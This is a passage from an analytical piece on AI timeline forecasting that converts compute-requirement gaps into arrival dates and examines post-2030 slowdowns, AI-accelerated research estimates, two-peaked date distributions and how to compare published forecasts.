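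A low *λ* makes the transition after 2030 more gradual. If hardware growth drops from 3.55x to 1.4x a year, algorithmic progress eventually slows to 27% of its old rate, but the extra progress during the slowdown adds up to log10(1/0.27)/*β* OOMs. With *λ/β* held at 0.95, that is 0.5 OOMs if *λ* is 1 and 1.8 OOMs if *λ* is 0.3. At the reference path's later rate of 0.25 OOMs a year, dates for very large gaps come two years earlier if *λ* is 1 and seven years earlier if it is 0.3.

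Progress also lags because developers need time to master much larger training runs, and the effect of this lag on a date depends on how the forecaster measured the gap. Measuring from the largest completed run makes the date earlier, because today's clusters could already train larger models, so runs can keep growing quickly for a while after hardware slows. Two extra years of growth at 1 OOM a year would move the date for a 5-OOM gap from 2038 to the start of 2032. If the forecaster measured from what existing clusters could train, the model arrives two years after the necessary compute, in 2040.

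### Extrapolating in years instead of compute

Some forecasters doubt that adjusting for compute improves a forecast. One critic argued that a straight line drawn against calendar time is a better guide until investment stops completely or AI massively speeds up research. The critic's example was computer chips, whose progress up to 2010 fits a straight line better when plotted against time than against the logarithm of the industry's revenue and investment. Cumulative investment fits much better than annual investment, but still slightly worse than time. On this view, a forecaster in 1990 who adjusted for investment would have predicted chip progress badly.

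One reply is that if a collapse in investment would break the trend, a moderate fall should slow it. The critic answered that some progress has to happen in sequence, whatever the budget, and that moderate positive and negative influences tend to cancel out. Another participant doubted the comparison, arguing that chips get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience producing them, whereas a model's time horizon depends on the scale of its training.

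The record of AI progress can't settle the dispute, because compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Any measure that rises steadily with compute also rises steadily with time. The positions separate only when compute growth changes. With Whitfill and colleagues' estimates, halving the growth of compute has these effects:

| What drives progress | Fall in horizon growth |
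|---|---|
| Calendar time alone | None |
| Compute, with algorithms improving at a fixed rate | 26% |
| Compute, with algorithms depending on compute and growing staff | 45% |
| Compute, with algorithms depending on compute alone | 50% |

The Llama and Qwen results count against the top row, since larger models with the same algorithms do have longer horizons, but they don't rule out the other three. For dates before 2030, the choice makes little difference, and a straight line needs fewer assumptions. For the 2030s, it is hard to justify ignoring a fall in spending that forecasters already expect. Some allowance for slower algorithmic progress also seems right, even if full proportionality is too strong an assumption.

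### How AI-run research enters a model

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, built its AI Futures Model around the opposite feedback. The model links effective compute to the speed of research in a loop:

1. More effective compute produces AI systems that are better at coding and have better research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments and learn from the results.
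2. Better coding lets the developer set up experiments faster, though the supply of experiment compute limits how many it can run.
3. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable.
4. The resulting research raises software efficiency, with diminishing returns as ideas become harder to find.
5. Software efficiency multiplied by training compute gives the new level of effective compute, and the loop starts again.

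The loop speeds up without limit only if AI systems improve faster than ideas get harder to find. Under the median settings of December 2025, with only research taste improving, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the last. In 38% of simulations, successive doublings got faster. In August 2026 the group also accounted for the time a developer needs to train a new model before benefiting from better software, which made very fast accelerations less likely.

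The model still needs a compute requirement. The group originally set it by choosing a time horizon that would correspond to an Automated Coder, an AI that a leading company would value more than its human software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers. It also described a simpler forecast that, like the conversion from OOMs to years, divides a gap by a growth rate. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2x and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20x, and assumed that uplift minus one doubles every five months. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

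### METR's evidence from Anthropic

The strongest evidence that this feedback has begun comes from inside Anthropic. METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

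The main measurement is reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4 times. METR suggested that the index might have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

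METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, though they thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. If they are right, the acceleration contradicts the assumption that compute is the only input to better algorithms.

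Outsiders can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. The redactions cover METR's reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI (Cotra, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026) and its analysis of bottlenecks (Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but readers can't verify this. METR took no payment for the work, and it had the right to disclose where its conclusions depended on redacted material.

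METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment by METR, gave people eight hours to make a model-training script run faster, with randomly assigned AI assistance. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. The experiment compared two AI models on one well-defined task, so it doesn't measure how much either speeds up a whole laboratory.

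### Forecasts of a superhuman researcher in 2027

Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which is close to 2^0.8, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher to arrive in 2027 if developers did not deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would do better with only automated researchers than with the best human researchers and no AI.

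| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, using only simulations with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent improvement in research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift gained per point of the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Labour uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |

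The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because these methods draw on much of the same information about Anthropic. The earliest date also depends on a model that did not predict the speed-up. Less than three months before, even the group's most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7x acceleration by November. Keeping only the simulations that matched METR's estimate selects those with unusually strong feedback, which then give unusually fast progress. The mismatch may instead mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues examined this possibility without reaching a firm conclusion. When they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of only 1.2x in May 2026, the predicted dates moved later.

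Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the shift towards earlier dates but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

### A faster reference path

If effective compute on the reference path grew 1.7 times as fast before 2030, it would gain 1.7 OOMs a year from the start of 2027. A 5-OOM gap would then take 5/1.7 = 2.9 years to close, at the end of 2029 and about eight years before the original date of 2038. The table shows results for other speed-ups from METR's range, with growth after 2030 kept at 0.25 OOMs a year.

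| Speed-up before 2030 | OOMs gained by 2030 | 5-OOM gap closes | 8-OOM gap closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 2038 | 2050 |
| 1.1x | 3.3 | late 2036 | late 2048 |
| 1.4x | 4.2 | early 2033 | early 2045 |
| 1.7x | 5.1 | end of 2029 | mid-2041 |
| 2x | 6.0 | mid-2029 | 2038 |
| 3x | 9.0 | late 2028 | late 2029 |

The saving is so large because the 2.1 extra OOMs gained before 2030 would otherwise take more than eight years of slow growth afterwards. If the multiplier is below about 1.7x, part of the 5-OOM gap remains to be closed in the 2030s, and the date gets later quickly as the multiplier falls.

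The 2029 date assumes that the speed-up applies to effective compute. METR measured the speed-up in points on a capabilities index, so a 1.7x rise in the index has to correspond to a 1.7x rise in OOMs per year. The date also assumes that the speed-up applies to the work the milestone requires. The measurement covers well-specified tasks, but an AI that can transform the economy would presumably also need the judgement that METR found lacking in November. If judgement improves more slowly, the gap for that milestone will shrink more slowly than the index suggests.

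The original rate of 1 OOM a year must also exclude the speed-up. It is based mostly on measurements from before October 2025, so multiplying it by 1.7 is reasonable. A forecaster who has already raised the rate to fit 2026 models, for instance because pretraining loss fell steeply, would count the speed-up twice by also multiplying by 1.7.

The hardest condition is that the faster pace must last three years. Better algorithms contribute about 0.48 OOMs of the original annual growth. AI-run research doesn't directly make chips cheaper or budgets larger, so to reach 1.7 OOMs a year in total, algorithms would have to contribute about 1.2. That means improving 15x a year instead of 3x, two and a half times their old rate in OOMs. Cotra points out that researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the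 increase in algorithmic progress, here about sixfold.

Even a sixfold increase would support the new pace only briefly. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the uplift from AI must keep rising to hold the rate steady. Cotra estimated that doubling Anthropic's overall progress for several months might need an uplift of about 10x, close to the 12x that staff informally reported. With Whitfill and colleagues' values for labour and experiment compute, sustaining 1.7 OOMs a year indefinitely would require research labour to grow about 40-fold every year. If it grew tenfold a year, the long-run rate would be about 1.3 OOMs a year, and the 5-OOM gap would close in early 2034. Progress could stay above that rate for a year or two while diminishing returns set in.

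Rapidly improving AI systems could meet this demand. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026, so informed forecasters have recently underestimated the feedback. If the speed-up keeps rising above 1.7x, the gap closes even sooner. If it fades after one year, it adds only 0.7 OOMs and brings the date forward to early 2035.

Physical compute also has to keep growing, and developers have to choose to move at the faster pace. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that, during METR's assessment, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. The end-of-2029 date assumes no such restraint, so a forecaster who expects some would not use it as their own estimate without adjustment.

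## Converting a probability distribution, and when it has two peaks

Forecasters are rarely sure enough of the compute requirement to give a single number, so they usually give a requirement distribution, which assigns a probability to each size of gap. They then have to convert it into a distribution over dates.

A forecaster can convert each percentile as if it were a single requirement, because a larger gap always closes later on any one growth path. If there is a 10% chance that the gap is smaller than 2.4 OOMs, there is also a 10% chance that the milestone arrives before developers have gained 2.4 OOMs.

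Suppose the gap at the start of 2027 follows a normal distribution with a mean of 5 OOMs and a standard deviation of 2. The table converts this distribution into calendar years on the illustrative reference path, where growth drops from 1 to 0.25 OOMs a year at the start of 2030. For comparison, it also shows the results for constant growth and for the gradual decline with a three-year time constant.

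| Percentile | Gap (OOMs) | Constant growth | Reference path | Gradual decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 2.4 | mid-2029 | mid-2029 | mid-2029 |
| 50th | 5.0 | 2032 | 2038 | late 2032 |
| 90th | 7.6 | mid-2034 | early 2048 | late 2039 |

The 10th and 90th percentiles are equally far from the median in OOMs, and with constant growth they are also equally far from it in years. With the gradual decline, the 90th percentile is seven years after the median but the 10th is only about three years before it, because growth is slower in later years.

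Converting percentiles one by one requires a single growth path. A forecaster who is also unsure about growth has to simulate many combinations of compute requirement and growth path, then read the percentiles from the simulated dates. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) warns that the median date from such simulations can differ significantly from the date the model gives with every parameter set to its median.

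### From probability per OOM to probability per year

The chance that the milestone arrives in a particular year is the chance that the requirement lies among the OOMs that developers cross in that year. It depends on how many OOMs they cross and how much probability the forecaster gives to each. If growth slows to a quarter of its former rate, developers cross a quarter as many OOMs in a year, so the chance that the milestone arrives that year also falls to about a quarter.

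In symbols, let *R*(*t*) be the OOMs gained by time *t*, *f* the probability per OOM in the requirement distribution, and *g*(*t*) the growth rate. The probability per year is

**p(t) = f(R(t)) × g(t)**

| Date | OOMs gained | Probability per OOM | OOMs per year | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2028 | 1 | 2.7% | 1 | 2.7% |
| Start of 2029 | 2 | 6.5% | 1 | 6.5% |
| Just before 2030 | 3 | 12% | 1 | 12% |
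| Just after the start of 2030 | 3 | 12% | 0.25 | 3% |
| 2034 | 4 | 18% | 0.25 | 4.4% |
| 2038 | 5 | 20% | 0.25 | 5% |
| 2046 | 7 | 12% | 0.25 | 3% |

The last column has two peaks, one just before 2030 and a lower one in 2038. Each value is the probability per year at a single moment. The probability for a full calendar year is the average of this rate over the year, which is 9% for 2029, still higher than for any other year.

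The most likely single year is 2029, but the median is 2038 because the tallest peak contains little of the total probability. The chance of arrival before 2030 is 16%, and the other 84% is spread thinly over decades.

Newspapers have confused these two measures. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published the *AI 2027* scenario, named after the year its authors thought most likely. Their medians were later. Several outlets then compared 2027 with the medians from the group's new model. AI Futures Project staff called this a mistake because it exaggerated how far their forecasts had moved. In the worked example, the same comparison would show a nine-year delay even though the forecast had not changed.

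### When a second peak appears

Differentiating the formula gives the condition for the probability per year to rise or fall. Written as a proportional change,

**p′/p = g × (f′/f) + g′/g**

The first term is the proportional rise in requirement density as developers move to higher OOMs, and the second is the proportional change in the growth rate, which is negative during a slowdown. The probability per year falls when the growth rate falls proportionally faster than the density rises. For a normal distribution, *f*′/*f* is (mean − *R*) divided by the square of the standard deviation.

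On the reference path, growth falls by 75% at the start of 2030, before developers have gained any more compute, so the probability per year also falls by 75%, whatever the requirement distribution. After that, growth is constant and only the first term affects the probability per year, which rises again as long as higher OOMs are more likely than the ones already crossed. If the requirement distribution has one peak, the dates have a second peak only if the most likely requirement is above the 3 OOMs gained by 2030.

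With a mean of 2 OOMs, developers pass the most likely requirement before growth slows in 2030, so the probability per year has only one peak. A normal distribution with this mean and a standard deviation of 2 OOMs also puts 16% of its probability on gaps below zero, which would mean developers could already have trained the system by the start of 2027. Removing that part and scaling up the rest leaves a 63% chance of arrival before 2030. The probability per year peaks at 24% at the start of 2029, drops from 21% to 5% when growth slows, and keeps falling. The median arrival date is in mid-2029, but the distribution has a long tail, with the 90th percentile in 2037 and the 99th in 2045.

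A large requirement has the opposite effect on the peaks.

| Mean gap | Chance before 2030 | Rate just before 2030 | Rate just after | Second peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 63% | 21% | 5% | None |
| 5 OOMs | 16% | 12% | 3% | 5% a year in 2038 |
| 8 OOMs | Under 1% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 5% a year in 2050 |

In the last row, the 2030 peak is a small bump and the most likely date is 2050. Growth is four times slower at the later peak, so that peak is taller whenever the most likely OOM has more than four times the density of the OOM reached in 2030. For a normal distribution, this happens when the mean is more than about 1.7 standard deviations above the OOM reached in 2030. With a standard deviation of 2 OOMs, the two peaks are equally tall at a mean gap of 6.3 OOMs.

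### How a gradual or uncertain slowdown removes the dip

Whether a second peak appears depends heavily on how suddenly growth slows. With a mean of 5 OOMs and the three-year gradual decline, growth at first falls by 25% a year while the requirement density rises by 50% a year, so the probability per year keeps rising. It reaches about 13% at the end of 2030, then falls and does not rise again, because developers cross the most likely OOMs while growth is still well above its final rate.

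The second peak disappears if growth slows gradually, even with a time constant of only one year. In that case, the probability per year falls from 12% in 2030 to between 5% and 6% in 2033, stays almost level for a couple of years, and then declines further. This requirement distribution produces a second peak only if the slowdown is nearly complete within a couple of years. Building projects already under way and improvements in algorithms would probably keep growth from collapsing that quickly, so a forecaster should usually expect a high peak with a long shoulder.

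Uncertainty about when the slowdown begins also makes the dip shallower. The drop is still sudden in the next table, which compares a slowdown certain to begin in 2030 with one equally likely to begin at the start of 2028, 2029, 2030 or 2031.

| Year | Slowdown in 2030 | Slowdown date uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| 2029 | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| 2030 | 3.2% | 5.4% |
| 2031 | 3.6% | 3.0% |
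| 2033 | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| 2038 | 5.0% | 4.5% |

When the date is certain, the probability falls by almost two thirds from one year to the next. When it is uncertain, the largest fall is a little under half, because the four possible drops occur in different years. A wider spread of dates would flatten the curve further. A forecaster whose forecast is smooth may therefore still be confident that growth will drop suddenly at some point.

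### Two peaks from separate scenarios

A date distribution can also have two peaks because the forecaster is combining two views. Suppose they think current methods might be enough, with a gap of around 2 OOMs, or might lack something important, with a gap of around 7. They give each view a 50% chance and a standard deviation of 1 OOM. The requirement distribution then has two peaks, so even constant growth of 1 OOM a year produces two peaks in the dates, in 2029 and 2034. On the reference path, the second peak is delayed to 2046 and is a quarter as high as the first.

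Two equally likely normal distributions with the same standard deviation combine into a curve with two peaks only if their means are more than two standard deviations apart. If the standard deviation in this example were 3 OOMs, the combined curve would have one broad peak, even though the forecaster would still give weight to both views.

Uncertainty about growth can also produce two peaks. A gap of exactly 5 OOMs closes at the end of 2029 if AI-run research speeds up growth by a factor of 1.7 until 2030, and in 2038 if it doesn't. A forecaster who considers both cases possible gets two separate clusters of dates, even with no uncertainty about the requirement.

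The cause of the two peaks affects how a forecaster should respond to evidence. Measurements in 2027 and 2028 could largely rule out one peak if the peaks depend on whether AI speeds up research, but they would help much less in deciding between the peaks if those come from a single broad requirement distribution and an expected slowdown. A published curve with two peaks is hard to interpret unless its author explains which reasoning produced it.

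### Long right tails in published forecasts

Barnett's May 2023 forecast has one of the clearest long tails. The most likely year for transformative AI (TAI) to arrive was 2029, but the median was 2045, with a 47% chance before 2043. He defined TAI's arrival as the first year when world output or energy use rose 30% above its previous peak, or when fewer than a billion people remained alive.

His requirement distribution, centred 7 OOMs beyond GPT-4, would give earlier dates at current growth rates. If effective compute has grown by 1 OOM a year since GPT-4's release, about 3 of those 7 OOMs remained at the start of 2027. If we keep his standard deviation of 3 OOMs, remove the part of the distribution where the remaining gap is negative, and convert the rest to dates using the reference path, the median is 2032 and the 90th percentile is 2046.

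Some of the 13-year gap between that median and Barnett's comes from faster growth than forecasters expected in 2023. Much of the rest comes from factors outside the compute calculation. Barnett thought TAI would probably arrive within 15 years, barring substantial delays or disasters, but he moved his overall median later to allow for regulation and the possibility that his model was wrong. He also expected a year or more to pass between training such a system and seeing its effect on economic growth. His distribution would therefore have a long tail even if compute growth never slowed.

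The position of his peak is not very precise either. Barnett drew the curve with sliders on the forecasting site Metaculus, which made it hard to combine a very low probability before 2027 with a steep rise afterwards. His first version gave a 2% chance of TAI before 2030. After a critic pointed to a model that gave about 28%, he raised his figure to 5% and later to 18%. He said that one later revision was mostly a better compromise in the drawing and that his beliefs had changed little.

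In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published a distribution with an even longer tail. His 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the Automated Coder were 2027.5, 2032.5 and 2085. In AI Futures Project figures from the following month, his median was January 2035 for a harder milestone, AI that at least matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Lifland's median is five years after his 10th percentile, and his 90th percentile is more than 52 years after his median. The reference path can explain only part of this asymmetry. On that path, his 10th percentile and median correspond to gains of 0.5 and 3.6 OOMs from the start of 2027. If the requirement distribution were symmetrical, its 90th percentile would be at about 6.8 OOMs, which developers would reach in 2045. Something else must explain the remaining 40 years, such as a long upper tail in the requirement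 distribution itself, or growth that keeps slowing after 2030.

Judgement accounts for some of the difference. To allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages, Lifland moved his model's median from late 2030 to mid-2032 and its 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. Kokotajlo, who used the same model with his own settings, put the probability of no AGI by 2050 at only about 6%. Their medians for the Automated Coder were about two and a half years apart, so they disagreed far more about the distant future than their medians would suggest.

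Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in April 2026 that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and that Lifland's had moved earlier by a similar amount. Both medians were earlier still by November, so the December 2025 distribution is useful mainly as an example of a long tail.

A later median often comes with a wider distribution. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty about the Automated Coder. The project replied that it should on average, but that evidence for later dates might increase the uncertainty, partly because compute and the number of researchers grow more slowly further in the future. On the reference path, too, raising the mean gap from 2 OOMs to 5, with the standard deviation fixed at 2, widens the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile from about nine years to nineteen. The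 forecaster is just as certain about the compute requirement, but compute grows at the slow rate over more of the range.

### AGI by 2030 or much later

Several writers have used the expected slowdown to argue that AGI will probably either arrive around 2030 or take much longer. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a well-known version of this argument in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, part of *Situational Awareness*. He had once thought it unreasonable to single out the 2020s, because people who don't know what AGI requires should spread their probability over many years. He changed his mind when he concluded that they should spread it over OOMs instead. He estimated that effective compute would grow by more than 10 OOMs in the 2020s, while Moore's law at its best had provided only 1 to 1.5 OOMs per decade.

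An even spread over OOMs concentrates the probability in the years of fast growth. Suppose a forecaster has no reason to favour any gap between 0 and 12 OOMs and treats them all as equally likely. On the reference path, the three years before 2030 contain 25% of the probability, and the next 36 years contain the other 75%. The probability per year therefore falls from 8.3% before 2030 to 2.1% afterwards.

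Aschenbrenner went further, writing that people could reasonably disagree about the median but that the most likely year should certainly be later in the 2020s or soon after. This claim depends on an assumption about how much compute AGI requires, as well as one about growth. With a mean gap of 5 OOMs and a standard deviation of 2, the most likely year is 2029, even though the median is 2038. But the claim fails with a mean gap of 8 OOMs, because the second peak is then more than five times as high as the first. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs far more compute than developers will have in 2030 can accept all of Aschenbrenner's claims about growth and still expect a later date.

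The size of the slowdown is also uncertain. A commenter on Aschenbrenner's argument calculated from his figures that investment supplied about 40% of the growth in effective compute, better chips 20% and algorithms 40%. If only investment stopped growing, effective compute would grow 40% more slowly and the probability per year would fall by 40%, compared with 75% on the reference path. The commenter estimated that if AGI would otherwise arrive in 2029 and investment ran out in 2028, the delay would be only about a year. Another participant thought algorithmic improvements were running out as well, which would make the fall larger.

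In June 2025 the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel made the argument more briefly on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) website, writing that timelines were "very lognormal" and that AGI would come "this decade or bust". He explained that the second phrase meant a lower probability in each later year, because he thought training compute couldn't keep growing as fast after 2030 and most progress would then have to come from algorithms.

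A lognormal distribution has a single peak and a long right tail. If the requirement is normally distributed in OOMs, the dates are exactly lognormal when each doubling of the waiting time adds the same number of OOMs. Growth then slows steadily from the beginning, rather than falling suddenly as in Patel's description, and the distribution of dates has no second peak.

"Or bust" rules out little even in Patel's own forecast, which gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as well as a person in any white-collar role by 2032 and so left half of the probability for later. He thought the lack of such learning was the main obstacle to useful AI workers. If overcoming it depends more on a new idea than on a certain amount of compute, slower compute growth need not reduce the yearly probability proportionally. One of the writers of *AI 2027* replied that automated coders would speed up algorithmic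 research enough to provide this ability by the end of 2028. Greenblatt answered that current training methods could in principle learn much as people do, and that AI systems mainly needed to get better at judging their own work and learning from fewer examples.

### Testing the argument against its own numbers

The most detailed recent version is *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, which its author updated in October 2026. The author expects growth in both compute and the research workforce to reach limits between 2028 and 2032, after which two years' worth of progress might take five to seven years. The yearly chance of developing AI that can contribute to AI research would then fall substantially, though the author expects the slowdown to be gradual.

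The article assigns rough probabilities of 40% to a fast scenario, in which transformative AI arrives within the next few years, 30% to a medium one, in which it arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else. If the fast scenario means arrival by the end of 2029, the probability averages about 12% a year from October 2026 through 2029 and 5% a year from 2030 to 2035. A slowdown that made two years of growth take five to seven years would reduce a steady 12% a year to between 3.5% and 5%, so the estimates are roughly consistent with the article's view of growth.

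The fall from 12% to 5% a year looks smaller when expressed as the chance that AGI arrives in a given year if it hasn't arrived already. That chance is about 15% a year in the fast period and still 11% a year from 2030 to 2035, because half of the probability left at the start of 2030 falls in those six years. Most of the fall therefore comes from the 40% of the probability already assigned to earlier years.

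In the worked example with a mean gap of 5 OOMs, the same measure falls from 14% just before 2030 to under 4% just after, then recovers to 10% by 2038 and passes 14% in 2042. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, the median moves only from 2038 to the second half of 2039. When the period of fast growth ends without AGI, the median shifts more if the forecaster expected a small gap. With a mean of 2 OOMs, it moves from mid-2029 to early 2034.

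We also can't infer the article's assumptions about the compute requirement from its probabilities alone. On the reference path, developers gain 3 OOMs before 2030 and another 1.5 by 2036, so the 40% and 30% correspond to 13% per OOM before 2030 and 20% afterwards. With the three-year gradual decline, they gain about 3.4 OOMs between 2030 and 2036, so the later figure is only 9% per OOM. The same probabilities are therefore compatible with a requirement that probably lies beyond the compute of 2030, or with one whose most likely values developers will already have passed by then.

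The strongest case for "by 2030 or much later" is that growth may depend on the size of the requirement, whereas the density formula uses the same growth path for every requirement. 80,000 Hours thinks AI might become good enough to help with research or pay for its own expansion before the limits take effect, in which case growth would continue or even accelerate. This is more likely if the requirement is small, so small gaps would tend to close quickly and large gaps slowly.

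As an extreme case, suppose growth before 2030 is 1.7 OOMs a year if the gap is 5 OOMs or less, and otherwise follows the reference path. With a mean gap of 5, half of the probability then falls before 2030 and half after 2038. A real feedback would produce a less sharp division, with some probability in between. But a forecaster who expects AI to speed up its own development has a reason to predict a deep dip in probability in the 2030s, even if compute growth slows gradually.

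## Comparing forecasts whose requirements differ

Two forecasters who agree about growth can still publish medians many years apart. The distance between their median dates depends on the OOMs between their median requirements and on how long developers take to cross them:

**difference between medians = disputed OOMs × years per OOM where the medians lie**

Barnett's and Cotra's central requirements differ by 1.6 OOMs when both are adjusted to 2023 algorithms. The table converts both this difference and the unadjusted difference of 3 OOMs into years.

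| Annual growth | Years per OOM | 1.6 OOMs | 3 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12x | 0.93 | 1.5 years | 3 years |
| 2.5x | 2.5 | 4 years | 7.5 years |
| 1.4x | 6.8 | 11 years | 20.5 years |

A commenter on *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* found the same pattern in Davidson's interactive model. Requirements of 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP gave dates of 2029 and 2044, so each additional order of magnitude added three years. When the commenter raised the model's returns to software research to match newer data, the dates became 2027 and 2033, and each order of magnitude added little more than a year.

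### Medians on either side of a slowdown

On the reference path, each OOM takes one year before 2030 and four years afterwards. Suppose two forecasters have mean gaps of 3 and 4 OOMs at the start of 2027, each with a standard deviation of 3 OOMs.

| Arrival before | Mean gap of 3 OOMs | Mean gap of 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 50% | 37% |
| 2034 | 63% | 50% |
| 2040 | 80% | 69% |
| 2050 | 95% | 91% |

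Their medians are 2030 and 2034. If growth after 2030 is 0.15 OOMs a year instead, the later median moves to nearly 2037, while the earlier one stays at 2030 and neither forecaster's probability for the years before 2030 changes. (These distributions put 16% and 9% of their probability on gaps below zero. Without those parts, the chances before 2030 are 41% and 31%, and the medians are 2032 and 2035.)

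The number of years between Barnett's and Cotra's forecasts has grown in the same way. If about 3 OOMs of Barnett's gap remained at the start of 2027, about 4.6 OOMs of Cotra's did, which puts their central estimates at 2030 and mid-2036 on the reference path. At the 2023 growth rate, developers would have covered the 1.6 OOM difference in a year and a half. Neither requirement has changed, but covering the difference would now take more than six years because it would happen after the slowdown.

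### Why probabilities by fixed years compare better

If a forecaster's cumulative probability is rising slowly when it reaches 50%, a small difference of opinion moves the median a long way. For small differences,

**years between medians ≈ difference in probability / probability per year**

In the example, the forecasters' probabilities differ by 13 percentage points in 2030, and the probability near the later median rises by 3.3 points a year, so the medians are four years apart. At 0.15 OOMs a year, the probability rises by only 2 points a year, so the same 13-point difference puts the medians more than six years apart.

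Hadshar, for example, kept the requirement distribution from Cotra's model and replaced her growth assumptions with the superforecasters' median forecasts, then with their most aggressive and most conservative ones.

| Growth inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | 2065 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | 2090 |
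| Superforecasters, conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Cotra's median and the median from the superforecasters' central inputs are 40 years apart, but their probabilities differ by at most 26 percentage points in the years shown. With the conservative inputs, the probability stays below 50% this century, so a reader can't tell from the medians alone how far that forecast is from the others.

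Medians can also hide a disagreement. In August 2026, three members of the AI Futures Project gave these dates for the Automated Coder (Lifland et al.).

| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

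Halstead's median is about a year from both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. But Kokotajlo put the probability of arrival by January 2030 at almost 90%, Halstead at 60% and Lifland at 50%, so Halstead's forecast for this decade was much closer to Lifland's than to Kokotajlo's. Their 10th percentiles fall within five months of one another, so the three barely disagreed about the earliest plausible dates.

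### Finding the source of a disagreement

Even probabilities for the same year don't show why two forecasters differ. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, Epoch AI's interactive model, with its default settings, gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median of 2036. Epoch's model sets the compute requirement differently from Cotra's and uses newer growth data, and either difference could account for the 14 years between the two medians.

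A forecaster can separate the causes in four steps:

1. Match the milestones, and the conditions attached to them. Mowshowitz distinguishes the date of a system with particular abilities from the date of its effects on the physical world, and both from the date after which human decisions no longer affect the outcome. One forecaster may also assume that nobody slows development on purpose, while another includes that possibility.
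2. Put both forecasts on one growth path.
3. Read off the requirement that each date implies, which is the number of OOMs gained on that path by that date.
4. Calculate how far the date moves when only the requirement changes, and how far it moves when only the growth path changes.

In the last step, the number of years attributed to each change depends on the order of the changes, because an OOM takes more years when growth is slow. John Crox's corrections to Davidson's model moved full automation from about 2040 to late 2028. If the requirement is lowered first, that change accounts for eight years and raising the growth rate accounts for a little over three. In the opposite order, raising the growth rate accounts for more than five years and lowering the requirement for six. Neither split is uniquely correct, so a forecaster should report both.

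### The AI Futures Project and the expert panel

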